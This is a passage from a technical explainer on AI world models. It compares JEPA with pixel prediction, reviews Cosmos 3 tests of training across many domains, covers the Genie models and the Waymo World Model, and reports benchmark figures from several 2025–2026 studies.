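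The theorem also guarantees little about rare events. With the same depth and failure rate as before, an outcome that happens once in 1,000 tries has an error bound of about 0.0033, more than three times its actual probability. An agent could treat the event as impossible and still meet the theorem's conditions, so broad competence doesn't guarantee that its model covers rare events such as the falling sofa.

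One objection is that nobody needs to build a world model on purpose if every capable agent learns one anyway. The roboticist Rodney Brooks argued in 1991 that the world is its own best model and that intelligent behaviour can come from reacting to it directly. Richens and colleagues reply that, since an agent cannot avoid learning a model, developers may as well train one explicitly. An explicit model can make learning more efficient, and people can inspect it and plan with it. That is a reasonable engineering judgement, but it doesn't follow from the proof.

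### Should a model predict pixels at all?

LeCun is the best-known critic of world models that generate video. He objects to what those models predict, not to their being general. He is executive chairman of the start-up AMI Labs (Brown University, 2026). He says the company is building "generic foundation models that can be applied to any situation" involving physical systems, as anneliesgamble reports in *AI for the Real World*.

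A language model can give a probability to every possible next word, because its vocabulary is finite. LeCun argues that a model can't do the same for every possible next frame of video. Much of what a camera records is also unpredictable and unimportant, such as the movement of each leaf beside the road. AMI Labs wants its models to ignore such details and predict in an abstract space instead.

Flow matching, the method behind Cosmos 3, avoids part of the problem by sampling futures instead of giving each one a probability. But the model still has to generate the leaves, which takes capacity and time.

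LeCun's alternative is the joint-embedding predictive architecture, or JEPA. An encoder, E, turns each observation into a short list of numbers. A predictor, F, takes the current list and an action and predicts the next list. Training compares that prediction with the encoding of what actually happened:

JEPA loss = | F(E(observation), action) − E(next observation) |²

A model that learns by reconstructing pixels adds a decoder, D, and compares images:

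pixel loss = | D(F(E(observation), action)) − next observation |²

The encoder and predictor learn together, so training pushes the encoder to drop details the predictor can't predict. LeCun compares this with the ideal gas law, which relates a gas's pressure, volume and temperature without using the positions of individual molecules. *An Introduction to World Models for Generalist Agents* (2026) also holds that a world model need not capture every aspect of its environment.

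JEPA models risk what researchers call collapse. If the encoder turns every observation into the same list of numbers, the predictor is always right and the loss is zero, but the model has learned nothing. This risk is central to Xing and colleagues' case against JEPA. They accept that a world model may reason in an abstract space, but they would train it with a loss based on real observations, because a model can't match different images by giving the same answer every time.

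Xing and colleagues have a second objection, which I find harder to answer.

The encoder may discard something that matters, such as a small warning light, and the JEPA loss will not penalise the omission. A pixel loss would, though only slightly.

JEPA's defenders add a term to the loss that forces the encodings to stay varied, which answers the objection about collapse. The objection that JEPA may discard a warning light because it is hard to predict is more troublesome. animajumdar asks whether predictable features are the same as useful ones. A pedestrian's sudden step off the kerb is hard to predict, but a car must not ignore it.

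Neither side treats attractive video as the goal. *PAN* (2025), which describes the model that grew out of Xing's proposal, warns that a model can score well on visual quality and still get the effects of actions wrong. animajumdar expects video models to dominate practical work in robotics for the next two or three years, partly because testing a robot's policy requires complete camera images as input. Over about five years, as robots take on longer tasks, animajumdar would bet that JEPAs will become a critical component.

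Speed is JEPA's clearest advantage so far. *From Generation to Simulation* (2026) reports that V-JEPA 2, a model from LeCun's former group at Meta, takes about 16 seconds to plan each robot action, compared with about four minutes for planning with generated pixels.

### What the maze result tests

In October 2026, a new JEPA was correctly reported to have raised success in a maze from 18 to 73 per cent. The result comes from *H-JEPA* (Zhang, Terver and colleagues, 2026), whose authors include LeCun. Both figures are for JEPAs, so the result doesn't show that abstract prediction beats pixel prediction.

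In the task, Visual AntMaze, a simulated four-legged robot has to find its way through a maze using images. A JEPA with one level scored 18 per cent. H-JEPA stacks several levels, and each step at one level covers twice as much time as a step at the level below. The top level plans a rough route to the goal, and its predictions become sub-goals for the next level down. This repeats down to the bottom level, which chooses the leg movements. H-JEPA scored 39 per cent with two levels, 73 per cent with three and 63 per cent with four.

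Zhang and colleagues found that the higher levels no longer encoded the robot's leg positions but still encoded its location in the maze. To test whether this abstraction mattered, they built a version that kept the hierarchy of time steps but used the same abstract space at every level. The three-level H-JEPA succeeded nearly twice as often as this version. This is good evidence for LeCun's idea that long-range plans should leave out short-lived detail.

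The benefit did not appear in every task. In two simulated tasks, pushing a block and moving a cube, the higher levels discarded little, probably because everything in those scenes changed at a similar speed. The three-level version did badly at pushing the block, where short recordings left less usable training data.

H-JEPA also supports the case for small, specialised models. Zhang and colleagues trained a separate model for each environment, using a very small image encoder, and the three-level version beat the single-level one in the maze while using less computing power. Planning still requires a lot of search, as the system tries 25 to 800 action sequences at each level and refines them over 30 to 90 rounds. *WARP-JEPA* (November 2026), a follow-up, replaces that search with a single pass that proposes several plans and picks the best.

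The most relevant result for a general model came from DROID, a collection of real robot recordings in which the room, lighting and objects change between episodes. A model trained only to predict scored zero there, no better than leaving the arm still. The background was the easiest thing to predict, so the encoder represented the room and discarded information about the robot. Three-quarters of the variation in its encodings was between episodes, compared with 28 per cent in the simulated cube task, where the scene barely changed.

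More varied data had made the original model worse. Zhang and colleagues fixed this by also training the model in inverse dynamics, so that its encodings had to include which action the robot had taken. Planning at two levels then worked better than planning at one and used less computing power. The researchers judged the plans by comparing the arm's planned path with a human operator's, and have not yet tried the method on a physical robot.

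## Does training on many domains together make the model better?

Training on many domains together usually improves the model modestly, though it barely helps in some domains and hurts performance in a few. Why it helps is less clear. For example, if a laboratory adds driving footage to its recordings of a robot arm, the model may get better at predicting the arm's movements. The footage may have taught it something that also applies to arms, or it may have improved because it trained for longer.

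With equal budgets, each hour of driving data would replace an hour of robot-arm data. Most published experiments instead keep the arm training the same and add data from other domains, so the total grows. That is reasonable when robot recordings are scarcer than computing power, but it doesn't rule out the second explanation.

### Adding one domain to another

The most direct test is in *Cosmos 3*. NVIDIA used eight sets of video with matching actions: one from moving cameras, one from cars, one from people filming their own hands, and five from robots. It trained one model for 2,000 steps on a single set, and another model for 4,000 steps on an equal mixture of that set and a second one, so both had the same amount of training on the first set. It then tested both models on the first set.

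For forward dynamics, the score was PSNR:

PSNR = 10 × log₁₀(peak² / mean squared error)

Here "peak" is the largest value a pixel can have. Each extra decibel means the squared error is about 21 per cent lower.

| Domain tested | Domain added | Change in PSNR (dB) | Approximate change in squared error |
|---|---|---|---|
| Moving camera | Driving | +0.86 | −18% |
| Moving camera | Google Robot | +0.79 | −17% |
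| Moving camera | Franka, one arm | +0.73 | −15% |
| Moving camera | Franka, two arms | +0.48 | −10% |
| WidowX robot arm | Google Robot | +1.39 | −27% |
| AgiBot robot | People's hands | +0.13 | −3% |
| People's hands | AgiBot robot | +0.03 | −1% |

The WidowX result is the easiest to explain, because both robots pick things up with a gripper. The camera results are harder to explain. Driving footage helped only slightly more than footage of a robot handling objects, even though the camera moves with the car and the footage should therefore teach a model a lot about moving cameras.

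NVIDIA's explanation is that all these domains help the model learn general skills, such as tracking objects and matching actions to motion. That may be right, but 2,000 extra steps of almost any video with actions might have had a similar effect. To find out, NVIDIA would need to train a camera-only model for 4,000 steps as well.

These results also come from early in training. Driving data raised the camera score from 11.96 to 12.82 decibels, which means the typical pixel error fell from about 25 to 23 per cent of the full brightness range. Both models still predicted poorly, and a gain that early may not last.

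The two Franka sets were tiny, with 23 hours of one-armed recordings and four hours of two-armed ones. Their gains from the extra data were small or mixed, although the smallest sets might be expected to benefit most. NVIDIA says the model quickly learned what it could from them. The two sets still helped other domains, as the camera results show.

First-person video of people helped the AgiBot robot much more when the model trained on it first. NVIDIA trained one copy of the model on video of people's hands and then on AgiBot data, and trained another copy directly on the AgiBot data. The first copy was 0.94 decibels ahead after 5,000 steps and roughly 1.3 to 1.6 ahead later on. The comparison isn't even, because the first copy had trained for longer in total, but its widening lead is a good sign for a shared base model.

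### Starting from a broadly trained model

NVIDIA also tested how much its mixed action training helped when the model was later specialised for a particular task. It took one copy of Cosmos 3 from before the mixed action training, when the model had learned only from images, video and sound, and another from after it. It then specialised both for the same task, with the same data and computing budget.

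| Task | Nano, before → after action training | Super, before → after action training |
|---|---|---|
| Recovering a car's path from video (error) | 1.20 → 0.98 m | 1.32 → 0.90 m |
| Generating video along a set camera path (error) | 1.61 → 1.24 m | 1.82 → 0.99 m |
| Predicting first-person video of hands (PSNR) | 15.22 → 16.12 dB | 15.34 → 16.19 dB |
| Predicting robot video (PSNR) | 23.24 → 25.52 dB | 22.69 → 26.04 dB |

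The copies with action training did better in every comparison, some by a large margin. For Super, the squared error in robot video fell by more than half.

These gains can't all be credited to variety, though. In the mixed stage, each copy had already been trained on the kind of task it would later specialise in, and had processed about two trillion more tokens. A model given the same amount of extra training on robots alone might have predicted robot video just as well, or better.

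The driving result is even weaker evidence for generality, because the model with more specialised training beat the more general ones. Two general-purpose 3D vision models, DepthAnything3 and VGGT, had path errors of 9.29 and 23.46 metres on the same six-second clips, far worse than Cosmos 3. *Cosmos 3* attributes its more accurate distances partly to specialised driving data.

LIBERO-10 is a better test of transfer. It is a set of ten simulated robot tasks that, by NVIDIA's count, involve a new body and a new environment. NVIDIA ran each copy of Nano 500 times at each stage of specialisation.

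| Specialisation steps | Success with action training | Success without it |
|---|---|---|
| 500 | 24.6% | 0.0% |
| 1,000 | 91.4% | 73.8% |
| 1,500 | 95.8% | 93.4% |
| 2,000 | 97.4% | 95.2% |

The early lead was large but had nearly disappeared by 1,500 steps. The final gap was 11 successes out of 500, which could be chance. Broad action training sped up learning on LIBERO-10 but didn't clearly produce a better robot policy.

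The copy with action training still did better on RoboLab, a simulated benchmark of 120 tasks. With specific instructions, it succeeded 39.7 per cent of the time, against 30.2 per cent for the copy without that training. With vague instructions, the rates were 20.6 and 16.7 per cent. It did worse on the most complex tasks with vague instructions, at 4.1 per cent against 7.1 per cent, but both copies succeeded too rarely there for the difference to mean much.

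One plausible reason for the contrast is that the robot policies in the RoboLab test received specialised training only on DROID's real-world recordings and then had to work in an unfamiliar simulator. On LIBERO-10, the policies could train in the environment where NVIDIA tested them. Broad training should matter more when the specialised data doesn't cover the test conditions.

### When domains get in each other's way

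Sharing weights between tasks can also do harm. When NVIDIA trained one small model on all three action modes, its forward dynamics got worse. The clearest sign of harm between domains comes from tests in which NVIDIA fine-tuned Nano on five sources of simulated video, first separately and then together, and scored the video the model generated from text.

The data that most improved a domain's score did not always come from that domain. Simulated driving lowered the driving score by 0.38 points and raised the robot score by 0.89. Simulated robots raised the robot score by only 0.23, and lowered the driving score by 1.03 and the score for industrial scenes by 1.22. A set of simulated physical interactions lowered the driving score by 1.42. Simulated people raised the robot score the most, by 1.23.

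Every data source lowered the score for human scenes, including the simulated people. NVIDIA attributes this to the gap between simulated and real humans, which is plausible because people notice small errors in how other people move. If so, the drop came from the quality of the data rather than from mixing subjects.

Combining all five sources was safer than relying on one. Every score rose except the one for human scenes, and driving gained 0.33 points. But the overall score rose by only 0.10, from 79.67 to 79.77, and NVIDIA gives no margins of error, so some of the smaller changes may be noise. A developer couldn't have predicted from a dataset's name which abilities it would improve.

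Adding sound to the training data did not make Nano worse at generating video from text. NVIDIA continued training two copies of Nano on the same video, one with the soundtrack and one without. The copy trained with sound scored 79.1 on this task, and the copy trained without it scored 78.6.

Developers can limit the loss of general ability by continuing to train on general data while they specialise a model. When NVIDIA specialised the Cosmos 3 reasoner, it mixed in one part general data for every four parts specialised data. The reasoner in Cosmos 3 Nano then scored 76.0 on driving questions, against 46.4 for Qwen3-VL-8B, the model it came from. Its general score also rose slightly, from 68.9 to 69.6.

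### Generalists against specialists

The best evidence against joint training comes from video games. *Probing the Impact of Scale on Data-Efficient, Generalist Transformer World Models* (Kim, 2026) trained a separate world model for each of 26 Atari games and one model for all of them, using 100,000 recorded steps from each game. On all four games where it compared models of the same size, the model trained on only that game made more accurate predictions.

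Kim's explanation is that the specialist can use all its weights for one game, while the generalist has to divide its own among 26. Making the generalist larger helped up to a point. Once it was big enough to fit its training data, enlarging it further, up to 1.2 billion parameters, never made its predictions worse on any game.

Increasing the specialists' size had less predictable effects. In six games, including Amidar and Breakout, larger specialists did worse because they memorised their limited data instead of learning how the game worked. Training on other games prevented this in the generalist, but the specialists were still more accurate.

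Kim also ran a small test that held the total amount of data fixed, a control that NVIDIA's study lacked. One set of models was trained on 100,000 frames of Amidar, and another on 50,000 frames of Amidar and 50,000 of Assault, a shooting game. The error rose between 12 and 24 layers for the models trained only on Amidar, but kept falling up to 48 layers for those trained on the mixture. Replacing Assault with Gopher helped much less. The test covered only two pairings, and it shows that mixing can delay overfitting, not that the mixed model predicts Amidar better overall.

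Cosmos 3 may show the same pattern. Without action training, the larger Super model did worse than Nano at recovering a car's path, following a camera path and predicting robot video. With action training, Super had lower path errors and better robot video than Nano. Broad training may have kept the larger model from overfitting, as in Atari. But Super had also processed far fewer tokens than Nano in pretraining, so it may have had more left to learn.

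Atari games are a hard case for shared training because a maze game and a shooting game have few rules in common. Robots at least work under the same physics. *Render the Robot, Generate the World* (Jangir, Mirakhor and colleagues, 2026) compares specialist and generalist versions of a world model called Doppel on three sets of robot recordings.

Doppel receives the joint positions and a computer-generated picture of the robot making each planned movement, so it doesn't have to learn what a given set of joint angles looks like on camera. The same method works for people. Jangir and colleagues trained versions on one, three and eight datasets, giving each version a similar amount of training on any given robot dataset. The five datasets added to go from three to eight contained a two-armed robot, a humanoid and people, but none of the three robots in the test. The scores are PSNR in decibels.

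| Test | One dataset | Three datasets | Eight datasets |
|---|---|---|---|
| DROID, familiar settings | 24.36 | 24.30 | 24.82 |
| DROID, new laboratory | 21.28 | 21.25 | 21.46 |
| BRIDGE, familiar settings | 26.62 | 26.55 | 26.54 |
| BRIDGE, new kitchen | 21.72 | 22.47 | 22.24 |
| RoboMIND, familiar settings | 31.10 | 31.07 | 31.30 |
| RoboMIND, new objects | 30.29 | 30.44 | 30.66 |

Training on three datasets made almost no difference in familiar settings but clearly helped in the new kitchen. The version trained on eight datasets beat the specialist in five of the six tests and lost the sixth by less than 0.1 decibels. This is good evidence that video of other bodies can help a model make predictions about a robot.

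The two versions still didn't get the same amount of training. The eight-dataset version trained for 189,000 steps, nearly four times as many as the three-dataset version, and it did worse in the new kitchen. Jangir and colleagues suspect overfitting. The three-dataset version's score in the new kitchen had reached 22.94 after about ten passes through the kitchen data and then declined, while its score in familiar kitchens kept rising. Stopping training earlier would have helped more than adding five datasets did.

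How the model receives actions mattered more than the number of domains. Adding pictures of the robot improved the DROID specialist by 1.47 decibels in familiar settings. Training on eight datasets instead of one added another 0.46 decibels.

In *Hydra-0*, Li, Wen and colleagues (2026) tested whether broad training helps with tasks that it didn't include. Their world model represents movement as the paths of points across the image. They trained it on about 2,200 hours of data from robot arms, human hands and handheld grippers, then adapted it to six such tasks, including moving a rope and sweeping with two arms. They compared it with a copy without the broad training and with a specialist model trained from scratch, using the same task data for all three.

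With all the task data, the broadly trained model had the best scores for image similarity and video quality on all six tasks, and it predicted the objects' motion most accurately on four. It was close behind on the other two, trailing the specialist by less than 0.15 pixels on the rope task. Most of its improvement came from the first 20 per cent of the task data, so a company with few recordings would benefit most.

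The specialist was at a disadvantage because it had no pretrained video model to build on. The copy that skipped the broad training is a fairer comparison, but the amount of computing used in training still differs. For the largest version, the broad training took five days on 32 NVIDIA H100 chips.

Models that choose actions show a similar pattern. *Vintix II* (2026) compares an agent trained on ten domains with single-domain agents of the same size, each trained on as much data from its own domain as the shared agent was. On test tasks from Meta-World, a set of simulated robot-arm problems, the shared agent scored 0.14 and the single-domain agent scored zero. In the other domains compared, the shared agent did about as well as the single-domain agents or slightly better.

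*EgoWAM* (2026) reports that training on data from people as well as robots raised the success rate for picking up objects from at most 5 per cent to between 17 and 28 per cent, provided the model also learned to predict the world. Adding the human data did not give the robot the sub-centimetre accuracy it needed for an insertion task.

*World Models for Embodied Intelligence* (2026), a survey, reaches a conclusion consistent with that limit. It finds that knowledge of hidden objects and empty space transfers widely between bodies, but knowledge of contact transfers only after adjusting for differences in materials, tools and motors.

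### Tasks the model never trained for

Broad training might also give a model abilities that nobody planned. Wiedemer, Li and colleagues tested this in *Video models are zero-shot learners and reasoners* (2025), using Google's video generator, Veo 3. Without training it further, they gave it an image and a written instruction and looked for the answer in the video it produced. To test edge detection, for instance, they asked it to turn the edges in a photograph into black outlines and fade out everything else.

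Veo 3 managed a wide range of tasks at least some of the time across 18,384 videos. It solved 78 per cent of small mazes within ten attempts, compared with 14 per cent for Veo 2, its predecessor from about half a year earlier. It scored 0.77 on edge detection in the best of ten attempts, while the best specialised model scored 0.90. Specialised models were also better at separating the objects in a picture.

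These figures show Veo 3's best results, which users can't rely on getting, because someone who doesn't already know the answer can't pick the best of ten videos. Rewording the instruction changed the success rate on one symmetry task by up to 64 percentage points. Veo 3 separated objects better against a green background than a white one, perhaps because its training videos included many green screens.

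Google's system also uses a language model to rewrite each instruction, and Wiedemer and colleagues accept that the language model probably solved the Sudoku puzzles. They found that a language model alone could not reliably solve the mazes from the picture. A follow-up, *Are Video Models Ready as Zero-Shot Reasoners?* (2025), graded six videos for each instruction and found only "some potential" for visual reasoning in Veo 3.

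The study is more than a year old, and newer video models may well have closed some of the gap with specialist models. It is still impressive that a model trained to generate video could find edges and solve mazes at all. It is unclear how much of that ability came from the variety of its training data, because Wiedemer and colleagues had no equally large model trained on a narrow set of videos for comparison.

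## How did one family of models come to serve both games and driving?

Waymo, the robotaxi company owned by Google's parent Alphabet, has its driving software practice for billions of miles on simulated streets. In February 2026 it announced the Waymo World Model, a new way to generate those streets. Waymo built it by adapting Genie 3, a Google DeepMind model for exploring imaginary worlds. The first Genie model, from two years earlier, could only generate crude platform games.

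### Learning the controls by watching

Bruce, Dennis and colleagues introduced the first Genie model in February 2024. They started with more than 200,000 hours of internet video and kept 30,000 hours of two-dimensional platform games, in which a character runs and jumps across a landscape seen from the side. The videos didn't show which buttons the player had pressed, so the model had to learn the possible actions from the footage alone.

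Genie had 11 billion parameters, divided among three parts. One, a video tokeniser, compressed each frame into tokens, much as Cosmos 3 does, but each of Genie's tokens came from a fixed list of 1,024.

The next part inferred the actions. During training, an encoder looked at the frames so far and at the frame that came next, and passed a hint to a decoder. The decoder had to reconstruct the next frame from the earlier frames and the hint:

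hint = encoder(frames so far, next frame), where the hint is one of 8 codes

predicted next frame = decoder(frames so far, hint)

Limiting the hint to one of eight codes, or three bits of information, stops the encoder from passing on the whole next frame. The decoder can already work out most of the picture from the earlier frames, so the most useful hint is whatever those frames leave open, such as whether the character jumps or keeps running. Training therefore pushed the codes towards representing the player's moves, although nobody had labelled any.

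The last part was a dynamics model, which predicted the next frame's tokens:

p(next tokens | past tokens, codes so far)

This is a transition model that uses inferred actions instead of recorded ones. Playing no longer required the encoder. A person supplied a picture and chose a code from 1 to 8. The codes had no names, so the player had to try each one to find out which meant "jump".

A code stands for whatever best explains the change on screen, which may not be something the player controls. If monsters often appeared without warning, one code could come to mean "a monster appears". The method suits platform games because the player's character causes much of the unpredictable movement. It suits driving less well because other drivers and pedestrians also cause a lot of the unpredictable movement on a street, and because eight codes are too few to steer a car.

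Bruce and colleagues tested whether the codes could help train agents. They used Genie to label videos of an expert playing CoinRun, a platform game, and trained an agent to imitate the expert's codes. The agent did as well as one trained entirely on real button presses, with as few as 200 examples of real presses to translate codes into buttons. This was promising for anyone with plenty of video but few recorded actions. Genie was barely playable as a game, though, because it produced about one frame a second and its memory covered only 16 frames.

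### From platform games to photorealistic worlds

Genie 2 moved to 3D at the end of 2024. In *Genie 3*, Parker-Holder and Fruchter (2025) announced the first version that people could explore in real time.

| Model | Date | Output | Duration, according to Google DeepMind |
|---|---|---|---|
| Genie | February 2024 | 2D platform games, about 1 frame a second | Memory of 16 frames |
| Genie 2 | December 2024 | 3D worlds at 360p | Up to a minute, mostly 10–20 seconds |
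| Genie 3 | August 2025 | 3D worlds at 720p, up to 24 frames a second | A few minutes, with a memory of up to a minute |
| Genie 4 | October 2026 | 3D worlds at 720p, 24 frames a second, with sound | Around a minute |

Genie 3 generates 24 frames a second, so it has about 42 milliseconds for each one. It can't prepare frames in advance because each depends on what the user does next. If the user turns back towards a temple last seen a minute ago, the model has to recover the temple's appearance from about 1,440 frames earlier.

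Genie 3 has no explicit 3D model of a scene, which some other methods store to keep walls and other objects in place. Parker-Holder and Fruchter describe its consistency as an emergent capability, meaning that it arose from training without anyone building it in. Without a stored 3D model, the worlds are easy to change, and users can type in a storm or a new character, which Google DeepMind calls a "promptable world event". But nothing guarantees that a temple will still be there when the camera turns back to it, and small errors build up as the sequence gets longer.

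Parker-Holder and Fruchter also list limits of Genie 3 that matter much more for driving than for fantasy worlds. The model has trouble simulating several independent agents in a shared space, such as cars in traffic. It can't reproduce real places with perfect geographic accuracy. Drivers need to read road signs, but the model often produces legible text only if the prompt supplies the words.

In January 2026, *Project Genie* (Rivas, Breece and Chambers, 2026) opened Genie 3 to Google's highest-paying AI subscribers in the United States. In the web app, users describe a world and a character, preview the scene as a still image, and then walk, drive or fly through it. Rivas and colleagues warned that characters might respond late and that worlds might not obey physics. The first release left out Genie 3's promptable events. In May, Google added Street View images so users could start from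 a real street.

Hadsell, Rivas and Qi (2026) announced the next version, Genie 4, on 27 October 2026. It generates sound as well as video, and its characters can talk to the user. Google says it is better at collisions, water and human movement. Users can move the camera with the keyboard and type changes to the scene as it runs.

Genie 4 also relies on other Google models. Gemini Omni, a video generator, helps keep its worlds realistic. For complicated events, Gemini, a language model, plans the action. It breaks a goal into steps, monitors the frames as they arrive, checks that each step has succeeded and changes the plan if the user intervenes, according to the launch announcement quoted in Deutscher's *Google introduces cutting-edge Genie 4 world model* (2026). In Cosmos 3, by contrast, the reasoner can't see a video while the generator is making it. Tejas Kulkarni, a research director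 at Google, expects more of these "hybrid world models", in which Gemini writes code and text and Genie turns them into a simulation, according to a TechCrunch report quoted in Slashdot's *Google's Genie 4 World Model Adds Audio, More Realistic Worlds* (2026).

### How long a world lasts

Reports differ on how long Genie's worlds last, partly because they mix up how long a scene stays consistent, how far back the model's memory reaches and how long Google lets a session run.

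Parker-Holder and Fruchter report that Genie 3 stays consistent for a few minutes and has a memory of about one minute. Google DeepMind's later product page, *Create your own worlds*, matches these figures. Project Genie originally stopped after 60 seconds, a limit on the service rather than the model, because every session ties up a lot of computing power. Google raised the limit to three minutes in November 2026, according to overfeed.news' *Google DeepMind releases Genie 4 world model to AI Ultra subscribers* (2026).

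*Google's Genie 4 lets you build worlds that sound and move* (Gangwar, 2026) reports that Genie 4's scenes stay consistent for up to two minutes, double Genie 3's limit. The TechCrunch report gives the same figure. That would make Genie 3's limit one minute, which matches the length of its memory and the old session cap, but Google DeepMind claimed that Genie 3 stayed consistent for a few minutes.

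According to Google DeepMind's *Genie 4* page, the model supports "around a minute of continuous interaction", which is the safer figure to use. By that figure, Genie 4 supports shorter sessions than Genie 3, though it looks and sounds better.

Even within that minute, objects and details can change when they shouldn't. Google DeepMind says the problem gets worse as a simulation runs longer, after several complicated edits, or as the user moves around. The sound is not always accurate either. Google DeepMind lists the same limits on independent agents, real places and text as it did for Genie 3.

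### Worlds for players and for agents

Share prices of several video game companies fell after Project Genie came out. The drop looks premature, because a game needs rules, a score and a way to save progress as well as a world to walk around in. The Chinese news site 凤凰网 reports in *谷歌向开发者开放世界模型Genie 4* (2026) that Genie 4 generates each frame from a moving window of recent frames, and that players can't return to a session once it ends.

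On a fast connection, the picture takes 0.2 to 0.5 seconds to respond to a key press, which is tolerable for sightseeing but too slow for an action game. Google suggests that developers use Genie 4 to prototype interactive experiences, show what a planned space would look like, and train robots and software agents.

Google DeepMind wanted to use Genie to train agents well before Genie 4. When it released Genie 2, it argued that a shortage of rich and varied environments had held back the training of general agents (Google DeepMind, 2024). Genie can produce a new game world from a sentence, whereas a studio takes years to build one.

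Parker-Holder and Fruchter tested SIMA, an agent that follows instructions in 3D worlds, by giving it goals in worlds made by Genie 3. SIMA pursued the goals by sending movement commands to Genie 3, which received the commands but not the goals, so it was not set up to make SIMA succeed. Parker-Holder and Fruchter showed examples of SIMA reaching its goals but gave no success rate.

The test also shows that Genie 3 supplies pictures but no reward, so some other system has to judge whether the agent has reached the red door. The agent can also do little more than move around. Typed events make Genie's worlds varied, but they change the scene from outside and aren't necessarily the agent's own actions.

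Gemini's role in Genie 4 raises a further difficulty. A system that checks whether each planned step has succeeded is useful to a film-maker who wants a character to catch a falling cup. If a developer is testing whether a robot can catch it, the same system could push the simulation towards a catch that wouldn't happen in reality. The prediction would then depend on the plan as well as on the action:

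p(next frames | past frames, action, plan)

Developers can reduce this risk by describing only the opening scene and leaving the outcome out of the prompt.

Price also limits the use of Genie 4 for training agents. Google opened it to subscribers on 18 November 2026 (Rivas and Kumar, 2026, *Genie 4 is now available*) and to developers a day later (*Genie 4 is now available on the Gemini API*, 2026). Generating video costs developers about $6.05 a minute, or $363 an hour, and the highest tier that 凤凰网 lists allows at most ten sessions at once. At this price, the 10,000 episodes that Ha and Schmidhuber used for one room of Doom would cost about $60,000 if each lasted a minute, and a general agent would need to practise in far more than one room. For now, Genie 4 makes more sense for testing an agent or adding variety to its training than for supplying all of its practice.

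### Turning Genie 3 into a driving simulator

Waymo, by contrast, wanted generated worlds to simulate events that its cars rarely encounter, such as tornadoes and escaped lions. These events are rare even in the nearly 200 million miles that its cars had driven without a human driver by the time it announced the Waymo World Model. Genie 3 had learned from a very large and varied set of videos, so it could draw on footage of things that Waymo's cars had never encountered.

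But Genie 3 produces only ordinary video, while Waymo's cars also use lidar, a sensor that measures distance by timing the reflection of laser pulses. For an object at distance d, with c the speed of light, the pulse returns after

t = 2d / c

A lidar pulse takes about 200 nanoseconds to reach a lorry 30 metres away and return. Millions of these measurements form a three-dimensional cloud of points. If the simulated cameras show a lorry at 30 metres and the simulated lidar puts it at 40, the test is worthless, because the driving software has received a combination of readings that could never occur on a real road.

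Waymo therefore trained the model further to generate matching camera and lidar data for Waymo's own sensors. The announcement doesn't describe the network or the training data, but Waymo's cars record both camera and lidar data on every trip, and a model could learn from those recordings which distances go with which pictures.

Lidar data for an elephant is harder to generate, because Waymo is unlikely to have many lidar recordings of one. The model has to combine what elephants look like, learned from video, with how lidar behaves, learned mostly from cars, buildings and people. Waymo's demonstration includes a 3D point cloud of an elephant on the road. This transfer is impressive, but Waymo would have little real data to check the result against.

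Engineers can control the simulation by changing the car's driving, the layout of the scene or a written description. Changing the driving lets them explore what would have happened if the car had acted differently. For example, if a Waymo car gave way to a van at a narrow gap, engineers can rerun the scene with the car going first and see whether that would have been safe.

Waymo could also reconstruct the recorded street in 3D, but the reconstruction breaks down if the new route strays too far from the original, because the cameras didn't record what was behind the van. Waymo says its model stays realistic in these cases. The model invents what the cameras missed, so the pavement behind the van may look convincing and still be wrong.

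Engineers can use layout controls to change the roads and traffic signals and decide where other road users go. This avoids some of Genie 3's trouble with independent agents, since an engineer can make a van pull out. But it doesn't determine how the van's driver would respond if the Waymo car then swerved. Written instructions can change the weather or the time of day, or describe a whole new scene.

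The model can also turn dashcam or phone footage into a simulation of what a Waymo car's sensors would have recorded in the same place. Waymo considers this the most realistic option because it starts from real events. For longer events, such as negotiating a narrow lane, Waymo has a version of the model that needs much less computing power.

Its examples of rare events include a flooded cul-de-sac with furniture floating in it, snow on the Golden Gate Bridge, a broken-down lorry facing the wrong way, a tumbleweed the size of a car and a pedestrian dressed as a T-rex. One simulated car has furniture balanced precariously on its roof, similar to the earlier example of the falling sofa.

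The Waymo Driver, a separate system from Genie, drives Waymo's cars. In a simulation, the world model generates what the sensors would detect, the Driver (the policy) chooses how to steer and brake, and the world model generates the result. The world model can still affect behaviour on real roads, because Waymo uses simulation to prepare the Driver and to judge whether it is safe.

The lack of any accuracy measure in Waymo's announcement is therefore a serious gap. Waymo calls the simulations "hyper-realistic" and shows many examples, but gives no error for the lidar distances and no comparison between simulated and real outcomes. It could measure some of this with recorded drives, by giving the model the first few seconds of a drive and the car's actual movements, then comparing the generated lidar with the recording. It could also run the Driver on both versions and count how often its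 decisions match. These tests would be much more informative about simulations of ordinary streets than about simulations of tornadoes.

### Compared with a model that knows only roads

Waymo says most simulation models in its industry are trained from scratch, using only the road data each company collects. Wayve's GAIA models come from this tradition.

Wayve trained GAIA-1 on British driving footage. For GAIA-2, released in March 2025, it added footage from the United States and Germany. GAIA-2 generates matching views from up to five cameras, and users can set the weather, the road layout and the positions of other vehicles as well as the car's own movements. GAIA-3, announced in December 2025, can replay a recorded drive with the car on a different path while the rest of the scene stays the same.

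These controls are very similar to Waymo's, although Waymo started from a general model and the other company started from driving footage. Both sets of controls seem to come mainly from training on driving data, as does the Waymo model's lidar output, which internet video could not have supplied. A model also can't learn from general training how the view from a particular car changes when its wheels turn by two degrees.

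The general base adds a wider range of things that can appear in the street. Waymo's fleet footage would teach a model little about elephants, as Waymo says. But a model trained on road data can still put familiar objects into unfamiliar arrangements, so Waymo goes too far when it suggests that such a model can learn only from the limited situations in that data. GAIA-2, for example, can place a car directly in the path of another, even if few of the recorded drives contained such a near miss. A broken-down lorry facing the wrong way is a similar case, because the lorry and the road are both familiar.

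The wider range matters most for objects and conditions the fleet has rarely or never recorded, such as floods, fires and large animals. Most crashes involve ordinary vehicles and people, so the safety benefit may be smaller than Waymo's more spectacular examples suggest. Starting from a general model could also improve ordinary scenes, for instance by making a cyclist's fall look more natural, but Waymo hasn't reported a test of that. To test it, Waymo would need to train one simulator from Genie 3 and another from scratch on the same driving data, then compare both with real events that neither had seen.

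## Can a model trained on video control robots?

Waymo keeps its world model separate from the software that drives its cars. Several robotics developers instead use the world model to choose a robot's movements, either by training it to output actions or by trying out possible actions inside it. Both methods work on real robots. One such model, Cosmos 3's robot policy, topped three leaderboards in mid-2026. But on tasks they weren't trained on, these models still fail more often than they succeed.

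### Predicting an action and its result together

Many robots now run on vision-language-action models, or VLAs. To make one, developers take a network that already handles pictures and text and train it on robot recordings until it can output movements. π0.5, from the American company Physical Intelligence, is a VLA. So is Gemini Robotics On-Device 2, which Google DeepMind (2026) released in July to run on the robot's own computer. A VLA estimates

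p(next actions | images, instruction)

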